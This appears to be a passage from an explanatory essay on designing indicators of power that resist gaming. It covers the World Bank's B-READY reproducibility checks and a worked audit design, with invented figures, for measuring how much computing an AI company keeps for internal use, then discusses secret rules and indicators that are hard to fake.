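Business Ready (B-READY), the World Bank's successor to *Doing Business*, combines answers from experts with surveys of firms. It scores countries on separate topics without an overall ranking, so governments have no single rank to lobby over. For the 2025 edition, reviewers also reran the code that turns the data into results. The World Bank's *B-READY 2025* states that the public can download the open data but needs permission for the rest.

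The reviewers also listed a *hash* for every data file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. A researcher who later gets permission to use the restricted data can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the files haven't changed since the review.

These checks would catch a mistake in the code or a later change to the data, but they might have missed the false score China received in 2017. Staff changed answers before publication, so rerunning the code would have reproduced that score. To catch such changes, the Bank would need to record a hash of each expert's answers as they arrive, give the hash to someone outside the team, and log the reason for every later change.

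Careful checking also can't settle whether an index measures the right thing. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank embarks on pilot phase of Business Ready project* (2024) reports that critics consider B-READY "label washing" because they think it keeps the old ranking's bias towards private business.

### A trial design: how much computing does an AI company keep for itself?

The same principles apply to AI, where one possible indicator of concentrated power is the share of a company's computing that it uses for its own purposes rather than for customers. If a company moves most of its chips to internal work, its staff may be using systems that outsiders have never seen, which could give the company a lead that others can't close. The figures in this example are invented.

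Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a proposed measure, which means working out how people might cheat on it before anyone relies on it. The company has the most obvious motive to report a low share, because a high share might attract regulators. It could do this in several ways, each leaving different evidence.

| How the company could lower its share | Evidence it does not control | What an auditor would need |
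|---|---|---|
| Label internal work as customer service | Customers' spending and published prices | Records of who ran each job and why |
| Sell computing to an affiliate and count it as a customer | Company registers | Contracts and invoices between the two |
| Rent machines elsewhere and leave them out | The cloud provider's bills | A right to question the provider |
| Count idle chips in the total | Electricity use | Records of how busy each chip was |

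Others could also distort the figure. A cloud provider that owns shares in the company might help the company distort it, and a government that uses the company's models for secret work might order the company to leave that work out. A company about to sell shares has a second reason to exaggerate customers' use, because investors want to see demand.

Outsiders could make a rough estimate without the company's help. Chip sales, power use and satellite images of data centres give an idea of the total, and revenue divided by prices gives an idea of what customers use. Suppose these suggest 100,000 chips in total and 70,000 working for customers, so the internal share is 30%. If each estimate could be wrong by 10,000 chips in either direction, the true share could be anywhere from

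(90 − 80) / 90 ≈ 11%

to

(110 − 60) / 110 ≈ 45%

The proxies could therefore expose a company that reported 3%, but not one that reported 15% when the truth was 30%.

An audit could narrow this range considerably. Every day, the company would send the auditor a hash of its complete job records, which reveals nothing about their contents. After the quarter ended, the auditor would randomly pick 400 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and ask to see what each chip was doing. If the company had rewritten its records, they would no longer match the hashes it had already sent. If the true share is 30%, an estimate from 400 chip-hours will be within about 4.5 percentage points of it 19 times out of 20, whether the company has 10,000 chips or a million.

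The auditor would still need a complete list of chips, because she can't sample a machine she doesn't know about. She could check the list against sales records and electricity bills. The company could also write false descriptions of jobs from the start, so she would need to interview some of the engineers who ran them, and those engineers would need legal protection. Someone other than the company should choose and pay her.

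After a few months' delay, the public could see what share of its chips a company keeps for itself and how many chips it has in total, while the job records stayed confidential. Publishing only the share would be misleading, because a company that keeps 10% of a million chips has 100,000 for itself, over five times as many as one that keeps 90% of 20,000.

Attaching a penalty to a particular number would be a mistake. Manheim cites an observation that airlines began to treat the regulatory limit on crews' working hours as a target. If a law required an investigation whenever the share exceeded 50%, many companies would probably report 49%. The figure would be more useful as a reason to ask questions, since a high share could equally mean that a company is testing its models carefully before release.

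### Who can challenge a secret rule?

A serious objection to secret criteria is that nobody can contest a judgement without knowing its basis. A company that fails a secret test can't show that the test was wrong. Secrecy can also hide abuses of the watchers' own power, because the public can't tell whether they applied the test equally to their friends.

Secrecy may also fail against the actors it should restrain. A large government can hire the experts who designed a measure or pressure someone who knows how it works, while a small one doesn't find out. A secret rule could then mostly penalise those with the fewest connections.

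The Kenyan results suggest that watchers often need less secrecy than they think, because publishing a rule weakens it much less if it was designed to withstand gaming. Random selection allows even more openness. Brazil could announce that it would audit municipalities and what it would look for, as long as nobody knew which ones the lottery would pick. If part of a measure has to stay secret, such as test questions about dangerous AI skills, a court or committee could review it in confidence, and the watchers could publish it after replacing it.

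### Hard to fake but beside the point

An indicator designed only to resist manipulation may measure something unimportant. The number of seats in a parliament is very hard to fake, but it doesn't show whether members can refuse the president anything. Much of what matters about power, such as whether a judge is afraid, leaves no physical trace.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem. Excluding every habit that people could easily change made the rules harder to game, but it also discarded useful information and sometimes made the predictions worse. Keeping those habits but giving them less weight worked better.

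Experts can notice changes in power that counts miss, which is a reason to use their judgement alongside facts that are harder to fake. Monitors should publish the expert ratings and the factual indicators separately, not just as an average. They can then see when the two diverge, as they did in the dispute over democratic backsliding, and investigate why.
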